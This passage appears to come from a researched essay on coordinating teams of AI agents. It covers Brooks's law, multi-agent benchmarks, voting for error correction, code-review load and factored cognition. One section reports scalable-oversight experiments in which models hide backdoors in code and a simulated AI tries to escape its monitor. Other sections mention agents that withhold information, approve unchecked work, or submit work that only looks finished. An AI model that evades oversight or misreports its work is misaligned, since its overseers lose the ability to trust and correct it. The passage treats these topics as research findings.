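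Garicano's model also predicts how new technology would change an organisation. Workers solve more problems themselves when knowledge becomes easier to acquire, but they learn less and ask for help more often when communication becomes easier. AI agents can do both easily, so the model doesn't show whether decisions in a team of agents would move down the tree or up.

The arrangement works only if workers notice which problems are too hard for them. A worker who doesn't realise that their solution is wrong has no reason to pass the problem upward. Noticing isn't always enough. For example, the Mars navigators saw that something was wrong with the thruster files but never reported it formally.

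### Adding workers to a late project

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, warned in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. He acknowledged that this rule, now called Brooks's law, was a gross oversimplification.

Suppose ten programmers have 30 person-weeks of work left, enough for three weeks, and their manager hires five more. For the first two weeks the newcomers produce nothing, and each takes up half of an experienced colleague's time. The team completes 15 person-weeks in those two weeks instead of 20. The remaining 15 take the enlarged team one more week, so the project still takes three weeks. The team now has 105 pairs of people instead of 45, and any time its members spend on additional communication will make the project late.

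Brooks's law is weaker for work that people can do without consulting each other. It should also be weaker for AI agents in one respect, because a new copy of a model can read its instructions in seconds instead of needing weeks of training, but adding agents still adds communication.

### Experiments with small AI teams

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison of AI teams with single agents among the experiments described here. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six benchmarks. The comparison covered 260 combinations in all, and they gave every arrangement the same tools and task instructions while trying to match the total computation.

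In one arrangement, three agents worked independently and a program joined their answers together without comparing them. In another, an orchestrator divided the task among three agents and checked their work, for at most five rounds. Kim and colleagues also tested teams of equals that debated their answers, and a hybrid with both an orchestrator and direct messages between workers. The table gives the average success rate of one agent, and the percentage by which that rate rose or fell with a team:

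| Task | One agent | Independent agents | With an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Finding information online | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

In financial analysis, an orchestrator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. It could assign regulatory news, company filings and effects on the business to different agents that had little need to consult each other. In Minecraft, a single agent would look up a recipe, move the materials into place and craft the item. The orchestrated team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory (which every agent could already see) and a third the crafting. The job was too small to divide and each step depended on the one before, so the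 team spent its effort on messages.

Teams also took more turns to finish, an average of 27.7 with an orchestrator compared with 7.2 for one agent. Kim and colleagues estimate that turns grow with roughly the 1.7th power of team size, close to the exponent of 2 expected from Brooks's count of pairs. They based the curve on averages for teams of only a few agents, so it provides little evidence about a team of 100.

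The best-supported statistical result was that teams stopped helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of the tasks. A better agent leaves less room for improvement, while the overhead of coordination remains. This suggests that as models improve, developers will gain less from dividing any given set of tasks, although they may attempt harder ones.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when an orchestrator checked the work. These factors estimate the extra computation that coordination failures caused, not the number of wrong answers. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks, only 1.2 times as many as single agents, which failed on 53.4%. Teams with an orchestrator failed at almost the same rate as single agents. The amplification factor by itself also had no significant effect on success once the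 analysis controlled for other features of the teams.

Another of their experiments bears directly on Drexler's claim that coordination needs only limited knowledge of the work. On the web-search tasks, they paired a stronger and a weaker model from the same company and varied which one was the orchestrator.

| Models | Stronger model orchestrates | Weaker model orchestrates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 19% | 21% |
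| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 37% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 18% | 23% |

In all three cases, the team did better when the stronger model did the searches than when it orchestrated. The differences are small for a set of 100 tasks, but they don't suggest that orchestrating was the harder job. A weak orchestrator still lowered scores. With OpenAI's and Google's models, teams that used the stronger model for both jobs scored at least 13 percentage points higher than either mixed team.

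The results partly changed when Kim and colleagues repeated the web-search test with three newer models. An orchestrator raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3.0 Pro's from 36% to 44% and Gemini 3.0 Flash's from 34% to 48%, whereas the older models had gained almost nothing on average. Even independent agents slightly outperformed a single agent with the two Gemini models, though not with GPT-5.2. A formula that had identified the best arrangement in 87% of earlier held-out cases was wrong for all three new models. These models are now about a year old, and one benchmark can't show whether newer agents have become better at coordinating in general.

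### When every agent needs every other

The agents in these teams could usually look up what they needed. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, made the agents depend on each other by splitting the data for a problem among them. Each agent saw only its own part, and every agent had to submit the answer to the whole problem. The agents could communicate but had no assigned leader. Liu and colleagues ran 1,620 experiments on 30 problems, with teams of 2 to 100 agents and three open-weight models. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best:

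| Who needs information from whom | Example | 2 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent can combine everyone's results | Find the largest number | 85% | 69% | 41% |
| Mostly neighbours | Calculate running totals | 62% | 28% | 14% |
| Potentially everyone from everyone | Sort a list | 36% | 10% | 0% |

The total amount of data grew with the team, so larger teams also had harder problems. To control for this, Liu and colleagues gave all the data to one agent. With the amount of data used for ten agents, a single GPT-OSS-120B solved 77% of the first kind of problem and 60% of the last, while teams of ten solved 51% and 9%. The last kind was somewhat harder for a single agent, but dividing the data lowered the success rate far more.

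These results fit the arithmetic for dependencies that cross the whole tree. When the agents had to find the largest number, nearly all of them sent their results to one agent, which needed only one number from each. Leaders also emerged on the problems that required information from everywhere, but these leaders had too much data to process, which made the results worse. A team might avoid this by appointing coordinators at several levels, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

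Many agents also failed to recognise when they needed more information, a weakness that would undermine Garicano's arrangement. In 37% of the runs whose logs Liu and colleagues classified, an agent submitted an answer too early, in one case after hearing from only 28 of 100 agents. In 30% the agents didn't agree on an answer, and in 29% they had all the data but miscalculated. Some runs failed in more than one way. Liu and colleagues didn't test closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude, so the percentages may not hold for the best commercial systems.

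### How AI teams fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues had already classified the failures of AI teams in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), using teams that ran mostly on models of the GPT-4 generation. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, summarise their scheme, which sorts 14 kinds of failure into three categories:

- **Specification problems** include agents that depart from the assignment or their role, repeat finished steps, or don't know when to stop.
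- **Misalignment between agents** includes agents that withhold information, ignore what another agent has told them, or guess when they should ask.
- **Verification failures** include agents that stop too early or approve work without checking it properly.

Albayaydh and colleagues observe that researchers had identified coordination between autonomous programs as a central problem long before language models existed. Agents now receive their roles and exchange messages in ordinary language, which leaves more room for ambiguity than a fixed message format. Clearer assignments could prevent some of these failures without changing the models, but an agent that ignores another agent's message will probably need better training or software that makes it respond.

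Kim and colleagues looked for similar failures in their own experiments. Single agents left out relevant earlier information at rates of 16% to 25%, and an orchestrator reduced this to 8%. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, occurred at a rate of 1.8% with an orchestrator, 3.2% in the debating teams, and 12.4% in the hybrid teams, where workers could also contact each other directly. In these experiments, direct contact created a good deal of confusion even in teams with only a few members, though it is the obvious way to relieve an overloaded coordinator.

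## Review and correction of errors

Even a well-coordinated team makes mistakes, and in a long project rare mistakes add up. If every step has to be right and each has a 99% chance of being right, a 100-step project succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a 1,000-step project succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts.

Dividing a job doesn't by itself stop errors from accumulating. A thousand agents taking one step each have the same chance of success as one agent taking all thousand, if their error rates are equal. Fresh agents may make fewer mistakes, as Anchan and Sen's did, but any fixed error rate will ruin a long enough job. Division helps mainly by creating places to check the work.

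### Checks between steps

Suppose a perfect check finds any error made since the previous check, and the agent then redoes that stretch of work. On average, finishing 1,000 correct steps takes this many attempts at a step:

| When the check happens | Steps taken |
|---|---|
| After every step | 1,010 |
| After every 10 steps | 1,106 |
| After every 100 steps | 2,732 |
| Only at the end | 23 million |

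Hora the watchmaker gained from stable subassemblies for the same reason: a failure destroyed only a little work.

Checks miss some errors. If 1% of steps contain an error, a check after every step that catches 90% of errors reduces the rate among accepted steps to about 0.1%. All 1,000 steps of a job are then correct 36% of the time. A check that catches 99% raises this to 90%. A check that is good enough for ordinary office work may therefore be inadequate for a long job.

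### Voting on each step

There is often no known correct answer to check a model's output against. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) instead ask a model the same question in separate runs until one answer has come up *k* more times than any other.

Let *p* be the chance that a vote is right. Meyerson and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every wrong vote goes to the same wrong answer. Suppose the right answer wins after *w* wrong votes. It must have received *w* + *k* votes, so that exact sequence of votes has probability *p*ʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − *p*)ʷ. Now reverse every vote in the sequence. The wrong answer wins instead, with probability *p*ʷ(1 − *p*)ʷ⁺ᵏ. The first sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever *w* is. Every sequence that the right answer wins has a mirror image of this kind, so the right answer's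 overall chance of winning is

*P* = 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

With *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 steps, and a job of 1,000 steps succeeds 99.9% of the time. Without voting, the same job would almost certainly fail. Each step needs slightly more than three votes on average, so voting roughly triples the computation.

| Lead required (*k*) | Success over 1,000 steps | Success over 1,000,000 steps |
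|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0% |
| 2 | 90.3% | 0% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 35.7% |
| 4 | 99.999% | 99.0% |

Raising the lead by one vote makes errors 99 times rarer, so the system can handle a job about 99 times as long. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the job's length. For *s* steps and a target success rate *t*, it is

*k* = ln(*t*⁻¹ᐟˢ − 1)/ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), rounded up.

Voting becomes very expensive if each agent has to take many steps before the vote. Two votes count as the same only if all their steps match. A run of *m* steps is entirely right with probability *p*ᵐ, and its likeliest rival, which has one particular mistake, has probability (1 − *p*)*p*ᵐ⁻¹. The right answer is still ahead by the same ratio as before, but in a long run most votes contain some other mistake and match nothing. If one step costs *c*, the whole job costs about

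*csk*/(*p*ᵐ⁻¹(2*p* − 1)).

The cost therefore grows exponentially with *m*. With *p* = 0.99 and the same *k*, runs of 10 steps cost 9% more than single steps, runs of 100 cost 2.7 times as much, and runs of 1,000 cost about 23,000 times as much. Longer runs need a smaller lead, but this saves very little by comparison.

In Anchan and Sen's illustration, the best length for a subtask was four or five steps, because each handoff lost some information. Meyerson and colleagues assume that a handoff loses nothing, so single steps are best in their calculation. Their assumption is reasonable for a puzzle whose complete state fits in a few lines of text.

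### A million moves without an error

They tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *D* disks takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves. Earlier research had found that the leading reasoning models of 2025, working alone, usually succeeded with five or six disks but almost never with many more.

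Meyerson and colleagues used a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves to solve. Each call to the model covered one move and had no memory of earlier calls. The prompt contained the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting positions.

Before the full run, they tried several models on random samples of moves. The error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks grew, and small models did about as well as more advanced ones. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before it answers, and required a lead of three votes. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

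The prompt contained the strategy, so the models never had to work out how to solve the puzzle or divide it. A short conventional program could also have produced the moves. Meyerson and colleagues say they wanted to separate execution from insight. On execution, their result is strong evidence that voting can make even a cheap model reliable over a very long job, if the plan is sound and each step has one right answer that the model usually finds.

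Researchers have also begun to use voting to decide how to divide a problem. Some agents propose ways to split it in two, others vote on the proposals, and the process repeats until the pieces are small enough to solve. The researchers describe their first results, on multiplying large numbers, as promising. A satellite design would be much harder, partly because two good ways of dividing it would seldom match word for word.

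### Correlated errors

Voting finds the answer that a model gives most often. Suppose that on one step the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If voting continues until one answer leads by three votes, the result is right only 23% of the time. With a required lead of ten, it is right less than 2% of the time.

If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error that voting can't correct, a 1,000-step job will succeed only 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), even with perfect results on all the other steps. That is about as often as a 100-step job with 99% reliability per step and no voting.

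The Hanoi run showed signs of this problem. If errors had been spread randomly across the moves, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two of the million moves. The actual number was much higher when Meyerson and colleagues accepted very long answers and used a program to repair badly formatted ones. One move took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason.

Before counting votes, the system discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asked again. Long answers often came from a model that had kept going over the same reasoning. The error rate was about 1 in 1,000 for short answers but rose to around 1 in 10 for answers over roughly 700 tokens. Few answers were that long, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which both votes were wrong.

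Discarding an answer wastes little computation when each answer covers one small step. If a share *v* of the answers survives, the number that must be generated rises by a factor of 1/*v*, so discarding 5% of them means generating about 5% more. Discarding doesn't catch wrong answers that are short and well formatted. For those, Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question between votes or using different models, in the hope that the runs won't repeat the same mistake.

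### Judging work that has no answer key

Two engineers will almost never produce identical designs for a battery bracket, so a coordinator can't choose a design by counting votes. Someone has to judge which is better. A calculation or a test can show whether the bracket is strong enough, but people may disagree for years about whether a research plan is good.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could judge plans of this sort. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them. Two researchers discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements the researchers held with strong confidence, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal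 as the researchers in 60% of these pairs, and nearly all the other models were within the range that guessing could produce. Other researchers would have agreed with the original researchers' preferences an estimated 77% of the time.

The experts also had trouble, agreeing with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions. Some disagreements arose only because someone had misread a proposal. The benchmark therefore covers cases that were unusually clear to people, yet most models still did little better than chance. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither side had a fair chance. By the reader's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and couldn't search the web.

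Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions, so Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. But general ability doesn't seem to guarantee this kind of judgement, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of agents. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points.

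Models do much better when they can use experiments to correct their errors. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them. The best human expert on each problem needed 2.3 times as much computation as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). In this test, the model could try something else when an idea produced a bad result, whereas a reviewer who must approve a plan before anyone has tried it has no results to learn from.

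Voting can make a weak reviewer more accurate if its errors are independent. A reviewer that is right 60% of the time would then reach 77% accuracy if voting continued until one option led by three votes. But a model that picks the worse of two proposals will probably pick it again when asked again. Its 60% may mean that it is reliably right about some pairs and reliably wrong about others, in which case voting would not improve its score.

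### Blind spots that author and reviewer share

The same problem arises when one model reviews another's work. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of errors. If each reviewer's misses are independent of the others', only 0.1% of errors get past all three. If they all miss the same errors, 10% get through, and the second and third reviews increase confidence in the work without catching any more errors.

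An experiment by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues, summarised in MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026), shows how a checker can inherit a blind spot. They used activation oracles, models that read another model's internal activity and answer questions about it in words. They built one oracle from a model fixated on Italian food and another from a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss its own fixation but caught the other. The pattern appeared again in 20 models that each had a secret word.

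Fornasiere and colleagues planted these quirks on purpose, and reading a model's internal activity is different from reviewing a design. But the plan-checking experiment by Jiang and colleagues gave a similar result with ordinary models and work. GPT-5.4's checking greatly improved another model's plans but did not improve its own. It may have missed the same faults when checking as when planning, or its plans may have had fewer faults that any checker could find.

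Using models from different companies as authors and reviewers should make their errors somewhat more independent. It can't guarantee independence, because the companies train their models on much of the same text. The safest way to check is to plant known errors in the work and count how many both models miss.

### Chains of weaker overseers

People may be unable to review an AI system's work directly if the system is more capable than they are. One proposal is for people to supervise a model they trust, which supervises a slightly stronger one, and so on up to the strongest. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well this might work.

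They had models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, two models argue opposite answers to a question, and a judge picks one.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides harmful behaviour in a program and the other inspects the program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to prevent a simulated AI system from escaping its developer.

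Each model received one Elo score for general ability and separate scores for overseeing and for evading oversight in each game. Under Elo, the rating system used in chess, a player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 1 game in 11.

In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but not much better at evading oversight. The Code results were more worrying because more capable models gained more as attackers than as inspectors. However, this was because they produced working backdoors more often, and they were no better at hiding them.

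Engels and colleagues then calculated the best number of links for a chain spanning a given gap in ability. For a gap of 400 points, with the best number of links in each game, the chance that every link holds was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. All four chances fell as the gap widened. The Debate figure is less impressive than it looks, since a judge who guesses is right half the time.

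A chain replaces one difficult act of oversight with several easier ones, but all of them have to succeed. In a simplified version of their model, skill on both sides rises point for point with general ability, and an overseer has an advantage of *a* points over an equally capable opponent. If *n* links span a gap of *D* points, each link holds with probability

*q* = 1/(1 + 10ˣ), where *x* = (*D*/*n* − *a*)/400,

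and the chain holds with probability *q*ⁿ. For a gap of 400 points, this gives:

| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | One link | Two links | Three links |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 56% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 94% |

Extra levels of review help only if the task already gives the overseer an advantage. Otherwise, they add more places to fail. This suggests that designers should first look for tasks in which errors are easy to spot, then decide how many levels of review to have.

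Engels and colleagues never ran a complete chain of overseers. They calculated its success rate from single games and assumed that the links fail independently, but a deceived overseer might pass its mistake up to the next one. They also told the models to be deceptive, and such models may behave differently from one that has learned to deceive. The percentages are best read as results for four simple games, and are weak evidence about the chance of keeping control of a real system.

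### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematical proofs can be reviewed with near certainty. In a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes every step of a proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. The check doesn't depend on the author's ability or honesty, so an AI system can try thousands of wrong steps and the program will reject them all.

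A program that checks proofs is nearly the perfect check in the first row of the earlier table. With it, a model that gets 99% of steps right needs about 1,010 attempts at single steps to complete a 1,000-step proof, and even a model that gets 10% right needs only about 10,000. Reviewers don't have to read the proof, but they must read the theorem's statement and definitions, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement would pass too. The checking program could also have a fault, though it is small and many people have examined it.

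Engineers can similarly use programs to check that two parts fit together, that a budget adds up or that a file has the right units, but no program can confirm that a satellite is worth building or that the specification includes everything the customer cares about. The flaws in an informal argument can also be spread across so many steps that a reviewer can't find them in any single one.

### Sending work back and starting again

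When a review finds a fault, someone has to decide which earlier step to return to. If a battery bracket is too heavy, for example, the coordinator can return it to the designer with a description of the defect.

Software projects provide some evidence on how AI agents respond to review comments. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, a request for the project's maintainers to review it and merge it into the main program. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined 33,707 pull requests written by AI agents. Maintainers merged 28.3% of them instantly, but when they sent work back with subjective comments, the agents often abandoned it. "The mounting hole is 2 mm too far to the left" is therefore a safer instruction for an agent than "this feels clumsy", though some real faults are hard to describe precisely.

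If several competent designers fail to make the bracket both light and strong enough, the problem is probably in the assignment. The coordinator then has to revise the plan for the whole battery assembly, and could give the bracket some of the wiring's mass allowance or choose different cells. If it can do neither within its limits, it passes the problem up a level. An agent that can't report that a task is impossible as specified will be tempted to submit work that only looks finished.

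Choosing different cells would also affect the heater and the wiring, whose designers relied on the original choice. The team has to find everything that depended on the old decision, return to the last sound version and redo the work from there. Software teams can roll back a change quickly because their tools store every earlier version. But restoring an old file doesn't show which later decisions were based on the faulty one, so each task needs a record of the results it used.

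In the example tree, a faulty leaf task usually spoils only itself. A faulty plan can spoil 10 leaf tasks if it is at the lowest coordinating level, 100 if it is one level higher, and all 1,000 if it is at the top. A reviewer with time to study 11 plans should therefore normally choose the top plan and the 10 directly below it, and review each before the work under it begins.

Some actions can't be rolled back. Nobody could retrieve the Mars Climate Orbiter, and an agent can't unsend an email. For actions like these, review has to come first, and the description of a bounded task should list which ones need approval.

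### The limits of human reviewing time

If a person spends half an hour reviewing each of the 1,111 tasks in the example tree, the full review takes about 555 hours, or 14 weeks of full-time work. AI agents might finish the same tasks in a day. Reviewing only the 111 coordinating tasks takes about 56 hours, and reviewing only the top 11 takes less than six.

Companies are already adding to the load on reviewers. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the pull requests merged per engineer. If people review every pull request, a company that reaches such a goal has to double its reviewing time, spend half as long on each request or let a queue build up.

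Much AI-written code seems to go in with little human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular software projects:

| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61% |
| By AI agents only | 7,625 | 23% |
| By people and agents | 4,034 | 12% |
| By people only | 1,316 | 4% |

So people took a recorded part in only 16% of cases. The true share is probably higher, since a maintainer can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment. Most reviews were light, with two or three comments on average. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests get reviews less often than people's, but the gap has been narrowing. Agents' pull requests also merge faster. Some of this lighter scrutiny may be sensible, because many of the changes are small and automated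 tests can catch some of their faults.

AI-written code takes people more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Zhong et al., 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes other research linking AI-written contributions to greater pressure on reviewers in open-source projects. Many of these projects now allow AI assistance only if contributors disclose it and a person takes responsibility for the result.

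The most dramatic figures come from a weaker source, the software vendor Hyrax (2026), which cites data that Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. In that data, the median time in code review rose by 441.5% and merges without any review rose by 31.3%, while completed tasks rose by only 34%. Both companies sell to software teams, and the figures can't show how much of the change AI caused, but they are consistent with reviewers being unable to keep up.

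*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort* describes a model that predicts which changes will take the most effort to review. It makes the prediction before anyone reads the change, using simple clues such as its size and the types of file it affects. The 20% of pull requests it selected included 69% of those that would take the most effort. This helps maintainers plan their time or reject contributions that would take too much effort to review. The model doesn't identify the most dangerous changes, which may be only one line long.

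*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that programs check everything they can check mechanically, and that accountable people make the final call on anything that alters a design decision or an agreement between two parts. Few changes need a person's decision, so the human workload could stay manageable as agents write more code. But a harmful change may not look like a decision. Nobody on the Mars Climate Orbiter project decided to replace newton-seconds with pound-seconds, so a rule that sent only decisions to people would have missed the error. The project needed an automatic check of the thruster files and someone responsible for making sure it ran.

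## Whether hard thinking can be divided

A proof assistant can check a very long proof because it judges each step separately. It may be harder to divide the work of finding a proof, choosing a military strategy or deciding which line of research to pursue. Since 2016, AI safety researchers have tried to find out whether people can divide hard thinking into pieces that each take only minutes, an idea they call factored cognition.

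### Copies consulting copies

In January 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an imaginary person called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine gives whatever answer Hugh would give if he had the same machine to consult. Hugh is consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano named this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He considered it his best precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment", though one with plenty of problems.

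Nobody can run an endless tree of people, but a model could learn to imitate a larger and larger part of one. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, set out a training method called iterated amplification:

1. A person receives a question and thinks of subquestions that would help to answer it.
2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
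3. The person uses their answers to answer the original question.
4. The model trains on many of these questions and final answers until it can give similar answers directly.
5. The person gets copies of the improved model, and the process repeats.

Amplification is the help that the person gets from the copies. Distillation trains one model to match the whole group's ability. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(*M*) as a person answering questions with access to model *M*, and the method as repeatedly training *M* to imitate Amp(*M*).

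At first the model's answers are useless, so the person can answer only easy questions, and the model learns to copy those answers. In the next round the model helps with the easy questions, so the person can answer slightly harder ones. Suppose the person always asks two subquestions. After one round the model imitates one person, after two rounds it imitates a person with two helpers, and after *n* rounds it imitates a tree of 2ⁿ − 1 people. Ten rounds give 1,023 people, and twenty give more than a million.

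Errors accumulate in a large tree as they do in a long chain of steps, so the method relies on people noticing bad subanswers when they combine them, for example because two conflict.

### A question tree

Christiano and colleagues use the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. Part of their tree looks roughly like this:

- Which design is better?
  - Which would be more useful?
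    - Which groups of passengers would each design serve badly?
    - How many people would use it, and could the busiest routes carry them?
    - How often would there be delays?
  - Which would cost more?
    - What did comparable projects cost to build?
    - What would maintenance cost over time?
    - How much disruption would construction cause?
  - What could go wrong with each?

Someone looking up the cost of comparable transit projects needs to know very little about passengers. The person at the top receives three answers and has to decide, for instance, how much extra money a shorter wait is worth. Christiano and colleagues want the model to learn such value judgements too. They hope that people can judge each small step, and that the steps will combine into answers nobody could have reached alone. The alternative is to build the transit system and wait ten years to see how well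 it works.

The division doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of a model working together do even 10% better than one, the model has something to learn from. The copies can also work one after another, and unlike people, they have no competing careers or departments to protect.

After training, the model answers directly and no longer uses the tree. It may have learned to treat the problem as a whole. In Drexler's proposal, by contrast, the work stays divided. Amplification could succeed completely and still produce a single system that does very large pieces of thinking at once.

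Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial problems, using a program in place of the person who would divide the questions. In one problem, a rule sent each of 64 items to another item, and the model had to work out where an item would end up after the rule was applied many times. To apply the rule 13 times, the program would ask for six applications, then another six, and then look up the last one itself. The models learned nearly as fast as models trained on the correct answers. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to divide a question, whereas the others needed tens of millions of correct answers. But the program already had a good way to divide every question, so the experiment couldn't show whether people can find one for real problems.

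### Programming in ten-minute shifts

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied whether people can divide hard thinking. Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a collection of puzzles that require mathematical insight and code. One simple problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each programmer had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor before another, who had seen none of the earlier work, took over.

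The players started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Ought concluded that relay was probably less efficient, at least with inexperienced players, but it hadn't run a rigorous comparison. Only 25 of the problems got more than five players.

One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes to read what others had tried. This participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In the longest relay, a mistake in one line of code was still there when the last of 41 players began.

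The relay players worked in a chain, so each had to pick up the whole problem from the previous player's notes. The result is therefore better evidence about the drawbacks of handoffs than about trees of separate subquestions. In 2019 Ought built software for working with such trees, in which each participant saw only one subtask.

### Judging an argument in pieces

Ought (2020) also tested whether people who each see a small part of an argument can together judge the whole. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

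| What judges could use | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the results. Another rule passed a step if roughly three-quarters of the judges thought it more likely than not. Under that rule, the group classified 59% of the claims correctly, compared with the 51% it would have scored by calling every claim false.

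The mistakes are more informative than the scores. In one case, the false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and in the quotations the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review, and the second expert couldn't fit it into a short quotation. A judge who had read the page would probably have seen that the claim was false. Ought thought larger trees and written rebuttals would help, but didn't test either.

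### Summarising whole books

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) applied the same approach to novels. The models were versions of GPT-3 and could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, while the novels averaged more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into passages, and a model summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of summaries until only one summary was left.

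People trained the model by writing summaries and comparing pairs of them. They judged each summary only against the text directly below it in the tree, so they didn't have to read the book. Judgements from people who had read it would have cost more than 50 times as much each.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than summaries written by people. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events. Its summaries of whole books also got lower ratings than its summaries at any single step, because they accumulated errors from every level.

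Some errors came from dividing the text. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand for a dance, but the model was given only that passage and described a proposal of marriage. Wu and colleagues point to a harder case, in which love or resentment builds up through details that are each too small to include in a chapter summary. The first-level summaries would omit the theme, and even a skilled summarizer working from them could not recover it.

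The experiment showed that people can usefully supervise work too large for them to read. It couldn't show whether people or models can find good divisions, since a fixed program made all of them. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so the method is no longer necessary for this purpose. Later research has moved to recursive agents, which choose their own subtasks, and to debates between AI systems.

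### Wentworth's objection

In 2022 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that everyday experience already shows how hard it is to divide thinking among many people. In an essay he described as deliberately uncharitable, he called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy". He wrote that most real bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, so good intentions wouldn't be enough to make HCH work either. In his view, good coordination and good interfaces are scarce, and adding people doesn't provide them.

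One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows what the business needs, and a lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expects an owner who is also an expert in contract law to get a much better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together. People have had centuries and strong financial reasons to solve this problem.

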